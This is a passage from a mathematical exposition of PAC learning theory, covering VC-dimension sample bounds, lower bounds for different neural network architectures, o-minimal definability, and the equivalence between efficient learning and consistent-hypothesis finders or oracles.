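We can't simply replace $|H|$ with $\Pi_H(m)$ in the union bound. Two functions that label the sample identically may have different true errors, because these also depend on inputs outside the sample. Vapnik and Chervonenkis solved this problem with a second sample, used only in the proof. Anthony and Bartlett's version is as follows.

Suppose that the sample error of some $h$ in $H$ differs from its true error by at least $\varepsilon$. If we draw $m$ fresh examples, where $m \geq 2/\varepsilon^2$, then with probability at least one half the error of $h$ on them is within $\varepsilon/2$ of its true error, and so differs from its error on the original sample by at least $\varepsilon/2$. The probability that the original sample is misleading in this way is therefore at most twice the probability that some function in $H$ has errors on the two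 samples that differ by at least $\varepsilon/2$. This second event involves only $2m$ inputs, on which $H$ produces at most $\Pi_H(2m)$ labellings.

Now fix the $2m$ examples. For each $i$, toss a fair coin to decide whether to swap the $i$-th example of the first sample with the $i$-th example of the second. All the examples come independently from $P$, so swapping them changes no probabilities. For any one labelling, Hoeffding's inequality shows that the coin tosses produce a difference of $\varepsilon/2$ with probability at most $2e^{-\varepsilon^2 m/8}$. The union bound over labellings then gives

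$$\Pr\big(|\text{sample error of } h - \mathrm{er}_P(h)| \geq \varepsilon \text{ for some } h \in H\big) \leq 4\,\Pi_H(2m)\,e^{-\varepsilon^2 m/8}.$$

If $d$ is finite, the exponential eventually outweighs the polynomial, so the bound goes to zero. If $d$ is infinite, $\Pi_H(2m) = 4^m$ and the bound never drops below 1.

In the realizable setting, the bad event is that some function fits the whole first sample but makes at least $\varepsilon m/2$ mistakes on the second. For any one function, the coin tosses put all the mistakes in the second sample with probability at most $2^{-\varepsilon m/2}$, so the bound becomes $2\,\Pi_H(2m)\,2^{-\varepsilon m/2}$.

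Combining these bounds with Sauer's lemma and solving for $m$ gives sufficient sample sizes:

$$m \geq \frac{4}{\varepsilon}\left(d\log_2\frac{12}{\varepsilon} + \log_2\frac{2}{\delta}\right) \quad\text{(realizable)},$$

$$m \geq \frac{64}{\varepsilon^2}\left(2d\ln\frac{12}{\varepsilon} + \ln\frac{4}{\delta}\right) \quad\text{(agnostic)}.$$

The first applies to any algorithm that returns a consistent hypothesis, and the second to any that minimizes the sample error.

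A perceptron with ten real inputs has VC dimension $d = 11$. At $\varepsilon = 0.05$ and $\delta = 0.01$, the realizable bound is about 7,570 examples, compared with the 1,480 that counting gave for binary inputs. The VC bound has worse constants but grows linearly in $n$, while the counting bound grows as $n^2$. With about 50 or more inputs, the VC bound is smaller even when the inputs are binary.

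### Why a finite VC dimension is also necessary

For binary classification, a class is learnable exactly when its VC dimension is finite. Anthony and Bartlett prove this equivalence in both the realizable and agnostic settings, leaving aside technical conditions that ensure the probabilities exist. The proof that finiteness is necessary also shows that no algorithm can learn from samples much smaller than those given above.

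In the realizable setting, suppose $H$ shatters a set of $d$ inputs, one of which has probability $1-8\varepsilon$ while the other $d-1$ share the remaining $8\varepsilon$ equally. Each of these rare inputs is labelled by an independent fair coin toss. Because $H$ shatters the set, every outcome of the tosses matches some function in $H$, so the problem is still realizable. Since the tosses are independent, any algorithm is wrong half the time on average on rare inputs missing from the sample. If $m$ is below $(d-1)/(32\varepsilon)$, the sample contains on average fewer than $(d-1)/4$ draws of rare inputs. When at least half of the rare inputs are missing, they have total probability at least $4\varepsilon$, and the average error is at least $2\varepsilon$. For some fixed labelling, the algorithm therefore fails with probability above $1/100$.

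Hanneke (2015), in *The Optimal Sample Complexity of PAC Learning*, combines this bound with an older one that accounts for $\delta$. For $\varepsilon \leq 1/8$ and $\delta \leq 1/100$, every algorithm needs at least

$$\max\left\{\frac{d-1}{32\varepsilon},\ \frac{1-\varepsilon}{\varepsilon}\ln\frac{1}{\delta}\right\}$$

examples. The bound also covers improper learners, since the argument never uses the form of the output. For the ten-input perceptron it gives only 88 examples, a long way below 7,570. The two bounds agree closely on how the sample size grows, but they leave a wide range for any particular problem.

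In the agnostic setting, the lower bound uses a distribution that spreads the probability evenly over the $d$ shattered inputs and makes each label 1 with probability above or below one half by an amount of order $\varepsilon$. To get close to the optimum, an algorithm must find the direction of the bias for most of the inputs. Detecting a bias of order $\varepsilon$ in a coin takes about $1/\varepsilon^2$ tosses, and the $d$ inputs act as $d$ separate coins. Anthony and Bartlett obtain a lower bound of $d/(320\varepsilon^2)$ examples for $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$ below $1/64$. A more refined version of the second-sample argument, which they credit to Michel Talagrand, removes the $\ln(12/\varepsilon)$ from the upper bound. Up to constant factors, the agnostic sample complexity is therefore $(d + \ln(1/\delta))/\varepsilon^2$, and minimizing the sample error achieves it.

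If $d$ is infinite, both constructions work for shattered sets of any size, so no finite number of examples is enough.

### The VC dimension of different architectures

For a network of step-activation units, we can bound the growth function one unit at a time. Once the outputs of the earlier units are fixed, a unit with $d_i$ weights and thresholds is a perceptron that can label the $m$ inputs in at most $(em/d_i)^{d_i}$ ways. Multiplying over all $k$ units gives at most $(emk/W)^W$ labellings, where $W$ is the total number of weights and thresholds. The VC dimension $d$ is therefore less than $2W\log_2(2k/\ln 2)$, which is at most of order $W\log W$. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) gives a similar layer-by-layer proof.

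The running example has $W = 61$ and $k = 6$. With $m = 1{,}024$, the formula gives the earlier figure of $2^{494}$ labellings of the binary inputs. For real inputs, solving $(emk/W)^W < 2^m$ numerically shows that the VC dimension is at most 414. Another theorem in Anthony and Bartlett's book shows that it is at least 51, even on binary inputs.

We can also put the growth function into the realizable bound without going through $d$. About 35,000 examples are then enough for the 61-weight network at $\varepsilon = 0.05$ and $\delta = 0.01$, whatever the precision of its weights, compared with 54,200 from counting 64-bit settings. In the agnostic setting, the new method has worse constants and requires about 12 million examples, compared with 2.17 million from counting.

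The VC dimension of a network can exceed its number of adjustable parameters, although the perceptron's does not. Some threshold networks with $W$ weights and only two or three layers have a VC dimension of order $W\log W$, so the upper bound has the right form. Other arrangements of the same number of weights may have a smaller VC dimension.

Modern networks mostly use activations other than step functions, most commonly the rectified linear unit (ReLU), which outputs its input if that is positive and 0 otherwise. Bartlett, Harvey and colleagues (2017), in *Nearly-tight VC-dimension and pseudodimension bounds for piecewise linear neural networks*, show that a ReLU network with $W$ weights and $L$ layers has a VC dimension of at most order $WL\log W$, and that some reach order $WL\log(W/L)$. The bounds cover any piecewise linear activation with a fixed number of pieces. Depth therefore affects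 the order of the bound for these networks, but not for threshold networks.

The lower bound relies on storing many labels in a single weight. Take $N$ weights $a_1, \dots, a_N$, each with $M$ binary digits after the point, and let each input specify a pair $(i,j)$. The first layer outputs $a_i$, later layers extract its digits one at a time, and the network outputs the $j$-th. Any labelling of the $NM$ pairs corresponds to some choice of digits, so the network shatters them. The number of parameters $W$ is proportional to $N + M$, and the number of layers is proportional to $M$. With $N = M$, the VC dimension is therefore at least of order $W^2$. Bartlett and colleagues get the extra logarithm by extracting several digits at a time. The construction fails in a threshold network because each unit passes on only a 0 or a 1, so the remaining digits are lost.

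The result depends heavily on the precision of the weights. A network with $W$ weights of $b$ bits each computes at most $2^{bW}$ functions, and shattering $d$ inputs takes $2^d$ functions, so $d \leq bW$ however deep the network is. At 16 bits per weight, a ReLU network has a VC dimension of at most $16W$.

The table summarizes the orders of growth, ignoring constants.

| Activation | Upper bound on $d$ | Values that some networks reach |
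|---|---|---|
| Step | $W\log W$ | $W\log W$ |
| Piecewise linear, $L$ layers | $WL\log W$ | $WL\log(W/L)$ |
| Piecewise polynomial, $L$ layers | $WL^2 + WL\log W$ | $WL\log(W/L)$ |
| Standard sigmoid, $k$ units | $W^2k^2$ | $W^2$ |
| Sine | none | infinite, with one weight |

The standard sigmoid $1/(1+e^{-a})$ is a smoothed step. A network of sigmoid units shatters every set that the corresponding threshold network shatters, because large weights make each sigmoid almost as steep as a step. The upper bound is much harder to prove, and a wide gap remains between it and the lower bound. If we replace the five hidden step units of the running example with sigmoids, the general $W^2k^2$ bound in Anthony and Bartlett's book gives an upper limit of about 195,000 on the VC dimension, while the lower bound is still 51. *Provable Benefits of Sinusoidal Activation for Modular Addition* (2025) still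 cites the same bound for sigmoid networks.

A class of functions with one real parameter can have infinite VC dimension. Let $h_a(x)$ be 1 if $\sin(ax) \geq 0$ and 0 otherwise, and consider the inputs $1, 2, 4, \dots, 2^{r-1}$. Set $a = 2\pi c$, where $c$ has the binary expansion $0.b_1b_2\dots b_r1$. Multiplying $c$ by $2^{i-1}$ moves the digit $b_i$ to the first place after the point, and whole turns don't affect the sine. The sine is therefore positive if $b_i = 0$ and negative if $b_i = 1$, so for every $r$, each labelling of the inputs is produced by some $c$. For example, to label the inputs 1, 2 and 4 as 1, 0 and 1, take $c = 0.0101$ in binary, which is $5/16$. The angles are then 112.5, 225 and 450 degrees, and their sines are positive, negative and positive.

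Requiring a smooth, steadily increasing activation does not rule this out. Anthony and Bartlett add a tiny ripple to the standard sigmoid:

$$s(x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-x}} + c\,x^3e^{-x^2}\sin x.$$

For small enough $c > 0$, this function increases everywhere, levels off at 0 and 1, and is as close to the sigmoid as we like. In the sum $s(ax) + s(-ax) - 1$, the sigmoid parts cancel, leaving $\sin(ax)$ times a factor that is positive whenever $a$ and $x$ are positive. A network with two hidden units of this kind therefore has infinite VC dimension.

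### A condition that most architectures meet

The rippled version differs from the sigmoid in containing a sine, which oscillates for ever. The notion of an o-minimal structure, from mathematical logic, is a general way to exclude such behaviour. We start with all the sets described by polynomial equations and inequalities, add the graphs of any other functions we want to use, such as the exponential, and then include every set we can build from these by combining them, taking complements and projecting onto fewer coordinates. The resulting collection is an o-minimal structure if every subset of the real line in it consists of finitely many points and intervals. Adding the exponential function satisfies this condition, but adding the sine violates it because the set where $\sin x = 0$ consists of infinitely many separate points.

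A function is definable in the structure if its graph belongs to the collection. For a network, we treat the weights as well as the inputs as variables. Kratsios, Cousins and colleagues (2026), in *Every Feedforward Neural Network Definable in an o-Minimal Structure Has Finite Sample Complexity*, prove that any fixed feed-forward architecture whose operations are all definable has finite sample complexity in the agnostic setting, even if its weights can be arbitrarily large. A sample of size

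$$m \geq C\,\frac{K + \ln(1/\delta)}{\varepsilon^2}$$

is enough for uniform convergence, where $C$ is a universal constant and $K$ depends only on the architecture.

If a network with a single weight $w$ is definable in an o-minimal structure, then for each input $x$ the values of $w$ for which it outputs 1 form finitely many points and intervals, and one number $B$ limits how many there are for all $x$. With $m$ inputs there are at most $2Bm$ endpoints, which divide the line into at most $4Bm + 1$ pieces, and the labelling is constant on each piece. The growth function is therefore at most $4Bm + 1$, which is less than $2^m$ once $m$ is large, so the VC dimension is finite. For $\sin(ax)$ no such $B$ exists, since each nonzero $x$ gives infinitely many intervals of $a$.

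Kratsios and colleagues check that the usual components of modern networks are definable, including ReLU and sigmoid activations, convolutions, normalization layers and attention. The theorem covers transformers, the architecture behind most language models, if the sequence length is fixed. Many transformers mark each word's position with sines and cosines, which are definable over a fixed, finite range of positions because they oscillate only finitely many times there. The theorem covers recurrent networks, which apply the same step repeatedly, only up to a fixed number of steps.

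The theorem gives no value for $K$, so it can't be used to calculate a sample size. It also doesn't help anyone find weights that fit the data. For a transformer that reads text, a finite VC dimension is unsurprising. With a vocabulary of $V$ words and sequences of length $T$, there are only $V^T$ possible inputs, so the VC dimension can't exceed $V^T$. The theorem is more informative for real-valued inputs such as sound or images. Anthony and Bartlett's book gives an explicit bound, but for far fewer operations than the newer theorem covers. If a program with $W$ parameters computes the label in at most $t$ steps, using only arithmetic, comparisons and exponentials, then $d \leq t^2W(W + 19\log_2(9W))$. Kratsios and colleagues conclude that finite sample complexity is too common to help anyone choose between standard architectures.

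### When rounding increases the sample size

If the rest of the calculation stays exact, storing the weights in fewer bits restricts the network to a subset of its original functions, so the VC dimension can't increase. Rounding the outputs, however, can make learning require more data, as Doron-Arad and Mossel (2026) show in *Why ReLU?* with an example that uses real-valued labels.

The inputs are $1, 2, 4, \dots, 2^q$, all equally likely. Each function multiplies its input by an unknown number $c$ between 0 and 1. With exact arithmetic, one example $(x, y)$ determines $c = y/x$, so the error is zero. If every output is instead rounded down to a multiple of $2^{-q}$, the label of $2^k$ gives only the first $k+q$ binary digits of $c$. Two values of $c$ that differ only in digit $2q$ therefore give the same labels everywhere except at the largest input, $2^q$. A learner that has not seen that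 input can't tell them apart, and a wrong guess gives an error of $1/(q+1)$. If $\varepsilon$ is smaller than this, any algorithm needs at least $q\ln(1/(2\delta))$ examples. With $q = 16$ and $\delta = 0.01$, that is 63 examples instead of one.

The sample size depends on $q$ only because $\varepsilon$ is required to shrink as $q$ grows. A learner that has seen the input $2^k$ can label every smaller input correctly, so it errs only on inputs above the largest one in its sample. About $\ln(1/\delta)/\varepsilon$ examples are enough to make those inputs rare, for any $q$. At a fixed accuracy, rounding therefore raises the sample size only from one to the usual $1/\varepsilon$ rate of the realizable setting. The exact version needs just one example because a single real-valued label can carry unlimited information, unlike a 0-or-1 label.

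### The cost of returning any consistent hypothesis

In the realizable setting, the upper bound multiplies $d$ by a factor of $\log(1/\varepsilon)$ that is absent from the lower bound. A small example shows that an algorithm that returns an arbitrary consistent hypothesis can't always avoid this factor.

Let $H$ contain every function that labels at most 10 of 200 equally likely inputs with a 1, so that $d = 10$, and suppose that the true label is always 0. Consider an algorithm that labels as many unseen inputs as it can with a 1. Its output is always consistent with the sample, but as long as at least 10 inputs remain unseen, its error is $10/200 = 0.05$, which is not below the target $\varepsilon = 0.05$. After $m$ draws about $200e^{-m/200}$ inputs are unseen, and this stays above 10 until $m$ is about 600. In general the algorithm needs about $(d/\varepsilon)\ln(1/\varepsilon)$ examples.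 An algorithm that labels as few inputs as possible with a 1 would have had zero error from the start, but the guarantee for consistent hypotheses has to cover both algorithms.

Majority votes remove the extra factor. Suppose we train two classifiers on separate samples of size $m$, and the first is wrong on a region of probability $p$. The second sample has about $pm$ correctly labelled examples in that region, so the second classifier's error there is at most of order $\frac{d}{pm}\log\frac{pm}{d}$. Multiplying by $p$ shows that both are wrong with probability at most of order $\frac{d}{m}\log\frac{pm}{d}$. If $p$ is about $\frac{d}{m}\log\frac{m}{d}$, as for an arbitrary consistent hypothesis, the logarithmic factor is now only about $\log\log\frac{m}{d}$.

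Hans Simon developed this idea, and Hanneke completed it with a recursive scheme that trains many classifiers on overlapping parts of the data. Their majority vote needs only order $(d + \log(1/\delta))/\varepsilon$ examples, which matches the lower bound up to a constant. Later work looked for simpler schemes, and *Efficient Optimal PAC Learning* (2025) also analyzes the training time. A particularly simple one is to split the sample into three equal parts, find a hypothesis consistent with each, and let the three vote. The vote is wrong only where at least two of them are wrong. Ishaq Aden-Ali and colleagues studied this rule in 2024 and conjectured that it is optimal. Rawal and Zhivotovskiy (2026), in *Majority-of-Three is Optimal*, proved the conjecture by showing that with probability at least $1-\delta$ the error of the vote is at most

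$$10^7\,\frac{d + \log(1/\delta)}{m}.$$

The constant is so large that this bound beats the older one for a single consistent hypothesis only when $\varepsilon$ is below roughly $2^{-2{,}500{,}000}$. The bound improves the rate of growth, but the proof does not show that voting saves examples at realistic accuracies. The output is also usually not a member of $H$. In the running example, it is a larger network in which three copies of the 61-weight network feed one more threshold unit. To build it, a learner still has to find a consistent setting of the 61 weights three times.

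## What a consistent-hypothesis finder must do, and why efficient learning needs one

A useful definition of a fast learning algorithm has to let the number of inputs vary as well as the number of points $m$. The number of ways a ten-input perceptron can label $m$ points grows like $m^{10}$, and Anthony and Bartlett describe a procedure that lists all of these labellings in time polynomial in $m$. If only $m$ could grow, picking the best labelling from the list would count as fast, even though the list for 1,000 points has about $5 \times 10^{23}$ entries, as counted earlier. The exponent rises with the number of inputs, so this method no longer counts as fast once that number can vary.

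### Graded classes and efficient learning

A graded class is a sequence of classes $H_1, H_2, \dots$, where $H_n$ contains the functions that the network with $n$ inputs can compute. The perceptrons form one graded class. We get another if we keep the five hidden units of the running example and let the number of inputs vary, so that the network has $5(n+1) + 6 = 5n + 11$ weights and thresholds. If the network has $n$ hidden units instead of five, we get a third, with $(n+1)^2$ weights and thresholds. A result about one of these graded classes need not hold for the others.

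A learning algorithm for a graded class is a single procedure that accepts samples with any number of inputs $n$, returns a function in $H_n$, and satisfies the definition of learning for every $n$. The sufficient sample size may now depend on $n$ as well as on $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$. Anthony and Bartlett call the algorithm efficient if it meets two conditions:

- its running time, on the worst sample of $m$ examples with $n$ inputs, is at most a polynomial in $m$ and $n$;
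- its sample complexity is at most a polynomial in $n$, $1/\varepsilon$ and $\ln(1/\delta)$.

For example, an algorithm that needs $n/\varepsilon$ examples and takes $m^2n$ steps on $m$ examples takes $n^3/\varepsilon^2$ steps in total. This count assumes that each real number occupies a fixed number of bits.

The second condition uses $\ln(1/\delta)$ rather than $1/\delta$ because doubling the sample should roughly square the probability of a bad output, as it does in the bound $e^{-\varepsilon m}$. Blumer and colleagues allow a polynomial in $1/\delta$, but Anthony and Bartlett regard the definitions as equivalent in a sense. Blumer and colleagues also require the returned function to be computable in polynomial time. Otherwise, an improper learner could return the training sample and postpone all the computation until someone asks for a prediction.

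### What the finder receives and returns

In the realizable setting, the computational part of learning is the following task.

An efficient consistent-hypothesis finder for $H$ takes $m$ labelled examples, each with $n$ inputs, for which some function in $H_n$ gives every label correctly. In time polynomial in $m$ and $n$, it returns a function in $H_n$ with zero sample error.

In the running example, the finder might receive 500 labelled lists of ten numbers and return 61 weights and thresholds. Its task does not involve $\varepsilon$, $\delta$ or $P$. It must succeed on every sample that has a consistent hypothesis, including samples constructed to be difficult.

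The definition does not say what the finder does when no consistent hypothesis exists. We can still detect this case by stopping the finder when its time limit runs out and testing any output on the $m$ examples. If there is no output, or the output is wrong on any example, no function in $H_n$ fits the sample.

The agnostic setting requires a sample-error minimizer, which accepts any sample and returns a function in $H_n$ with the least sample error, again in time polynomial in $m$ and $n$. If the best function in $H_n$ mislabels 7 of 500 examples, the minimizer must return one that mislabels exactly 7. Every minimizer is also a consistent-hypothesis finder, because the least sample error is zero whenever a consistent hypothesis exists. Coming within any requested gap of the minimum, in time polynomial in $m$, $n$ and the inverse of the gap, is no easier than minimizing exactly. Sample errors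 are multiples of $1/m$, so an algorithm given a gap of $1/(2m)$ must return a function that attains the minimum.

A randomized version of either algorithm needs to succeed only with probability at least $1/2$ over its coin tosses, for every sample. If we run such an algorithm $r$ times with fresh coin tosses and keep the output with the fewest mistakes, all the runs fail with probability at most $2^{-r}$, which is below one in a thousand for ten runs. With a finder we can stop at the first output that fits the sample, but with a minimizer we have to complete all $r$ runs, because we don't know the minimum and so can't recognize a success.

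Blumer and colleagues allow any fixed success rate $\gamma > 0$ instead of $1/2$ and repeat the finder up to $(1/\gamma)\ln(2/\delta)$ times, which leaves a failure probability of at most $\delta/2$. A finder that succeeds once in a hundred runs needs about 530 repetitions for $\delta = 0.01$.

### From a finder to an efficient learner

Suppose that the VC dimension of $H_n$ is at most a polynomial $p(n)$, and that $H$ has an efficient finder. In the realizable setting, replacing $d$ with $p(n)$ in the earlier sample bound for consistent hypotheses gives a bound polynomial in $n$, $1/\varepsilon$ and $\ln(1/\delta)$, which satisfies the second condition for efficiency. The finder's running time satisfies the first condition, so the finder is an efficient learning algorithm. The same argument works in the agnostic setting with an efficient sample-error minimizer and the agnostic sample bound.

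The networks with $n$ inputs and five hidden units have a VC dimension below $8.23(5n+11)$, by the general bound for threshold networks. So at $\varepsilon = 0.05$ and $\delta = 0.01$, about 2.7 million examples are enough for 100 inputs, and about 26 million for 1,000. The sample size grows in proportion to $n$, so only the search for the weights could prevent efficient learning.

A randomized finder is also enough. We allow half of $\delta$ for an unrepresentative sample and half for unlucky coin tosses. When $\delta = 0.01$, eight runs suffice, since the chance that all eight fail is at most $2^{-8}$, which is below 0.005. A learning algorithm in Anthony and Bartlett's sense receives only the sample, not $\delta$, so their proof makes the number of runs proportional to the sample size $m$. A smaller $\delta$ requires a larger sample, and therefore more runs.

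A finder alone does not guarantee efficient learning. Let $H_n$ contain every function of $n$ binary inputs. A finder for this class can store the sample in a table and output 0 everywhere else. But the class has VC dimension $d = 2^n$. With 30 inputs, $\varepsilon = 0.05$ and $\delta = 0.01$, the lower bound of $(d-1)/(32\varepsilon)$ requires every learning algorithm to use at least 671 million examples. An efficient learner can exist only if the VC dimension is polynomial in $n$.

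For binary inputs, we can also check this condition by counting functions. The VC dimension $d$ is at most $\log_2|H_n|$. Applying Sauer's lemma to all $2^n$ inputs shows that $H_n$ contains at most about $2^{nd}$ functions, so $\log_2|H_n|$ is at most about $nd$. Therefore, $d$ is polynomial in $n$ exactly when $\log_2|H_n|$ is.

### From an efficient learner to a finder

The converse, for proper learners, is less obvious because a learner has to do well only on random samples and may make a few mistakes, while a finder has to fit a given sample perfectly. Blumer and colleagues prove it with a construction from earlier work by Leonard Pitt and Leslie Valiant.

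Suppose that $L$ is an efficient proper learner for the realizable setting. Someone gives us a sample $z$ of $m$ labelled examples that some function in $H_n$ fits, and asks for a consistent hypothesis. Let $P_z$ be the distribution that picks one of these $m$ examples uniformly at random. The error of a function $h$ under $P_z$ is then its sample error on $z$:

$$\mathrm{er}_{P_z}(h) = \frac{\text{number of examples in } z \text{ that } h \text{ mislabels}}{m}.$$

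We set $\varepsilon = 1/m$ and $\delta = 1/2$, and let $m^*$ be the number of examples $L$ needs for these values. We draw $m^*$ examples from $P_z$, by picking from $z$ with replacement, and run $L$ on them. With probability at least $1/2$, the function it returns has error below $1/m$. The error is always a multiple of $1/m$, so an error below $1/m$ must be zero. The function also belongs to $H_n$, because $L$ is proper, so it is a consistent hypothesis for $z$.

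The procedure also meets the time limit, because $m^*$ is polynomial in $n$ and $1/\varepsilon = m$, and $L$ runs in time polynomial in $m^*$ and $n$. An efficient proper learner therefore yields an efficient randomized finder.

For a perceptron with ten inputs and $m = 100$ examples, $d = 11$ and $\varepsilon = 0.01$. A function that mislabels one of the 100 examples has error 0.01, which is not below $\varepsilon$, so the learner $L$ succeeds only if it returns a function that labels all 100 correctly. If $L$ needs as many examples as the realizable bound gives, we draw about 45,800 times from the list, and each example appears about 458 times. One run finds a consistent hypothesis with probability at least $1/2$, so $r$ runs find one with probability at least $1 - 2^{-r}$, which is above 0.999 for ten runs.

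The proof relies on two requirements in the definition of efficient learning. The learner must work for every distribution, including one concentrated on 100 points we chose. It must also work for every $\varepsilon$ in time polynomial in $1/\varepsilon$. A learner that only reached $\varepsilon = 0.05$ could mislabel four of the 100 examples, and one whose running time grew like $2^{1/\varepsilon}$ would need about $2^{100}$ steps to label them all correctly.

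In the agnostic setting, the same construction turns an efficient learner into a randomized sample-error minimizer. The sample $z$ can be arbitrary, and $\mathrm{opt}_{P_z}(H_n)$ is the least sample error on $z$. If the best function mislabels 7 of the 100 examples, the learner's output has error below $0.07 + 0.01$ with probability at least $1/2$, so it also mislabels exactly 7. For the ten-input perceptron, the agnostic bound requires about 101 million draws from the list of 100 examples. This is impractical, but the number of draws is still polynomial in $m$ and $n$.

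Together, the two directions show that a graded class has an efficient randomized proper learner in the realizable setting if and only if its VC dimension is polynomial in $n$ and it has an efficient randomized finder. In the agnostic setting, the same holds with a sample-error minimizer in place of the finder.

### H-CONSISTENCY and H-FIT

NP-hardness results usually concern yes-or-no problems, so Anthony and Bartlett define one for each search task. The input to H-CONSISTENCY is a sample, and the answer is yes if some function in $H_n$ labels all of it correctly. H-FIT also takes a whole number $k$, and the answer is yes if some function in $H_n$ mislabels at most $k$ of the examples. Setting $k = 0$ turns H-FIT into H-CONSISTENCY, so H-FIT is at least as hard.

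Theorem 23.7 in their book states that if $H$ has an efficient learning algorithm in the agnostic setting, then H-FIT is in RP. Suppose we want to know whether some setting of the weights mislabels at most 15 of 500 examples. We turn the learner into a randomized sample-error minimizer, run it on the 500 examples, and answer "yes" if its output makes at most 15 mistakes and "no" otherwise. This procedure has the two properties that define RP. A "yes" is always correct, because the minimizer has found a function in $H_n$ that makes at most 15 mistakes. If the true answer is "yes", the least possible number of mistakes is at most 15. The minimizer attains it with probability at least $1/2$, so we answer "yes" with at least that probability.

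If H-FIT is also NP-hard, then every problem in NP is in RP. This gives Theorem 23.8: if RP ≠ NP and H-FIT is NP-hard, $H$ has no efficient learning algorithm. If H-CONSISTENCY is NP-hard, the same reasoning rules out efficient proper learning even in the easier realizable setting. H-FIT can be hard when H-CONSISTENCY is easy, as with single perceptrons.

The assumption that RP ≠ NP has not been refuted. A proof of it would also show that P ≠ NP, and the Computational Complexity blog's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026) describes P versus NP as open in December 2026. The algorithm that refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis does not even speed up problems such as travelling salesman, because translating them into 3-SAT adds too many variables, as the same blog's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) explains.

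NP-hardness concerns the worst samples, and the proof extends it to learning by putting all the probability on such a sample. A fast algorithm might fail on these artificial distributions and still succeed on every distribution that arises in practice. Lance Fortnow makes a similar point about P ≠ NP, which could be true even if neural networks and satisfiability solvers work well on the cases people care about.

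### Why the argument needs a proper learner

Now suppose the learner is improper. If some function in $H_n$ fits the sample $z$, running the learner on $P_z$ still gives a perfect fit with probability at least $1/2$. But a perfect fit no longer proves that the answer to H-CONSISTENCY is "yes", because the learner may return a larger network or a lookup table that fits $z$ even when no function in $H_n$ does. Our procedure would then incorrectly answer "yes", which an RP algorithm must never do. The argument for H-FIT fails in the same way, because a predictor outside $H_n$ may make, for example, 3 mistakes where every function in $H_n$ makes at least 7.

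The ORs of ANDs discussed earlier are an example of this gap. An improper learner can learn them efficiently in the realizable setting, but Blumer and colleagues report that the consistency problem for formulas with at most $k$ terms is NP-complete for every fixed $k \geq 2$. Ruling out improper learners therefore requires a different kind of argument.

### Learning from yes-or-no answers

An improper learner doesn't have to find a consistent hypothesis. Suppose it has a consistency oracle, a subroutine that solves H-CONSISTENCY but returns only "yes" or "no". To label a new input $x$, the learner can query the oracle on the training sample with $(x, 0)$ added, then with $(x, 1)$ added instead. In the realizable setting, if the oracle returns "yes" for only one of these samples, that sample contains the true label of $x$.

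The oracle often answers "yes" for both labels, and choosing between them arbitrarily can then lead to a large error. Suppose $H$ is the earlier class of functions that label at most 10 of 200 equally likely inputs with a 1, and the true label is always 0. A learner that predicts 1 whenever the oracle answers "yes" for 1 will label every unseen input with a 1. After 100 draws, about 121 inputs are unseen, so its error is about 0.6. Any consistent function in $H$ has error at most 0.05. The learner can exceed this bound because no single function in $H$ agrees with all of its predictions, even though each prediction agrees with some function in $H$.

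Helmbold and Warmuth (1992), in *On Weak Learning*, solve this problem with random labels and a single query. Their algorithm puts the new input at a random position $t$ among $m-1$ training examples in random order. It keeps the true labels of the examples before position $t$, and labels the new input and each later input with a separate fair coin toss. It then asks the oracle whether $H_n$ can produce this labelling. If so, it predicts the label that the coin gave to the new input. Otherwise it predicts the opposite label.

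To see that this is right more than half the time, let $N_t$ be the number of labellings of the $m$ inputs that $H_n$ can produce and that agree with the true labels on the first $t$. A mistake happens if the coin gives the true label and the oracle answers "no", or if the coin gives the wrong label and the oracle answers "yes". The total probability of a mistake at position $t$ is

$$\frac12 - \frac{N_t}{2^{m-t}} + \frac{N_{t-1}}{2^{m-t+1}}.$$

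When we add this up over all positions, the fractions cancel except for the first and the last. Since $N_m = 1$, dividing by $m$ gives an average probability of a mistake of

$$\frac12 - \frac1m\left(1 - \frac{N_0}{2^m}\right),$$

where $N_0$ is the total number of labellings that $H_n$ produces on the $m$ inputs. For the ten-input perceptron with $m = 30$, at most 6.8% of all labellings are possible, so the prediction is correct with probability at least 53.1%.

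Boosting, which Robert Schapire and Yoav Freund developed around 1990, turns this small advantage into high accuracy. It trains many such predictors on samples that emphasize the examples earlier predictors got wrong, then combines their outputs by majority vote. The final predictor calls the oracle whenever it labels an input, and it usually is not a function in $H_n$.

Daskalakis and Golowich (2024), in *Is Efficient PAC Learning Possible with an Oracle That Responds "Yes" or "No"?*, use the oracle differently. When both labels for the new input are possible, their algorithm starts from each of the two labellings and flips randomly chosen labels, one at a time, until the oracle answers "no". It repeats this many times and favours the label whose labellings take more flips to reach a "no". After boosting, the algorithm needs about $d^3/\varepsilon$ examples in the realizable setting, ignoring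 logarithmic factors. In the agnostic setting, an oracle that returns only the least sample error is enough, with about $d^3/\varepsilon^2$ examples. With an oracle that returns a function in $H_n$, the sample size is proportional to $d$ instead of $d^3$. Daskalakis and Golowich leave open whether a learner with the weaker oracle must use more examples.

Conversely, Helmbold and Warmuth also prove that an efficient learner for the realizable setting, even an improper one, yields what they call a probabilistic consistency oracle. Given a sample of a suitable polynomial size $m$, this oracle must answer "yes" with probability at least $1/2$ if some function in $H_n$ fits the sample. For any $m$ inputs, it must answer "no" with probability 1 on at least a $1/p(m)$ fraction of the $2^m$ labellings, where $p$ is a fixed polynomial. It may answer either way on the remaining labellings.

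The oracle boosts the learner on the given sample and answers "yes" if the final vote labels all $m$ examples correctly. The vote depends only on a short list of examples, from which the learner produced the individual predictors. Suppose $m = 10{,}000$ and the list has 500 entries. Each entry is one of the 10,000 inputs with one of two labels, so there are at most $20{,}000^{500}$ lists, or about $2^{7144}$. The vote can therefore match at most about $2^{7144}$ of the $2^{10000}$ possible labellings, and the oracle always answers "no" on the rest.

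The prediction method can tolerate wrong "yes" answers from the oracle, but wrong "no" answers can make it fail. Helmbold and Warmuth give the example of a class with two functions, one always 0 and the other always 1. If the true labels are all 1 and a faulty oracle accepts only the all-0 labelling, their single-query algorithm is wrong more than half the time.

If errors are allowed only in this direction, a class is efficiently learnable in the realizable setting, possibly by an improper learner, if and only if it has a polynomial-time probabilistic consistency oracle. The oracle does not have to solve H-CONSISTENCY exactly, so it can exist even when that problem is NP-hard.

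## Single neurons: where a finder exists and where it does not

A perceptron outputs 1 when $w \cdot x \geq \theta$, where $w$ is its list of weights, $\theta$ is its threshold and $w \cdot x$ is the weighted sum of the inputs. During training we know the inputs but not the weights or the threshold, so each labelled example gives one linear inequality in $w$ and $\theta$. 500 examples with ten inputs each give 500 inequalities in 11 unknowns, and a consistent hypothesis is a solution to all of them.

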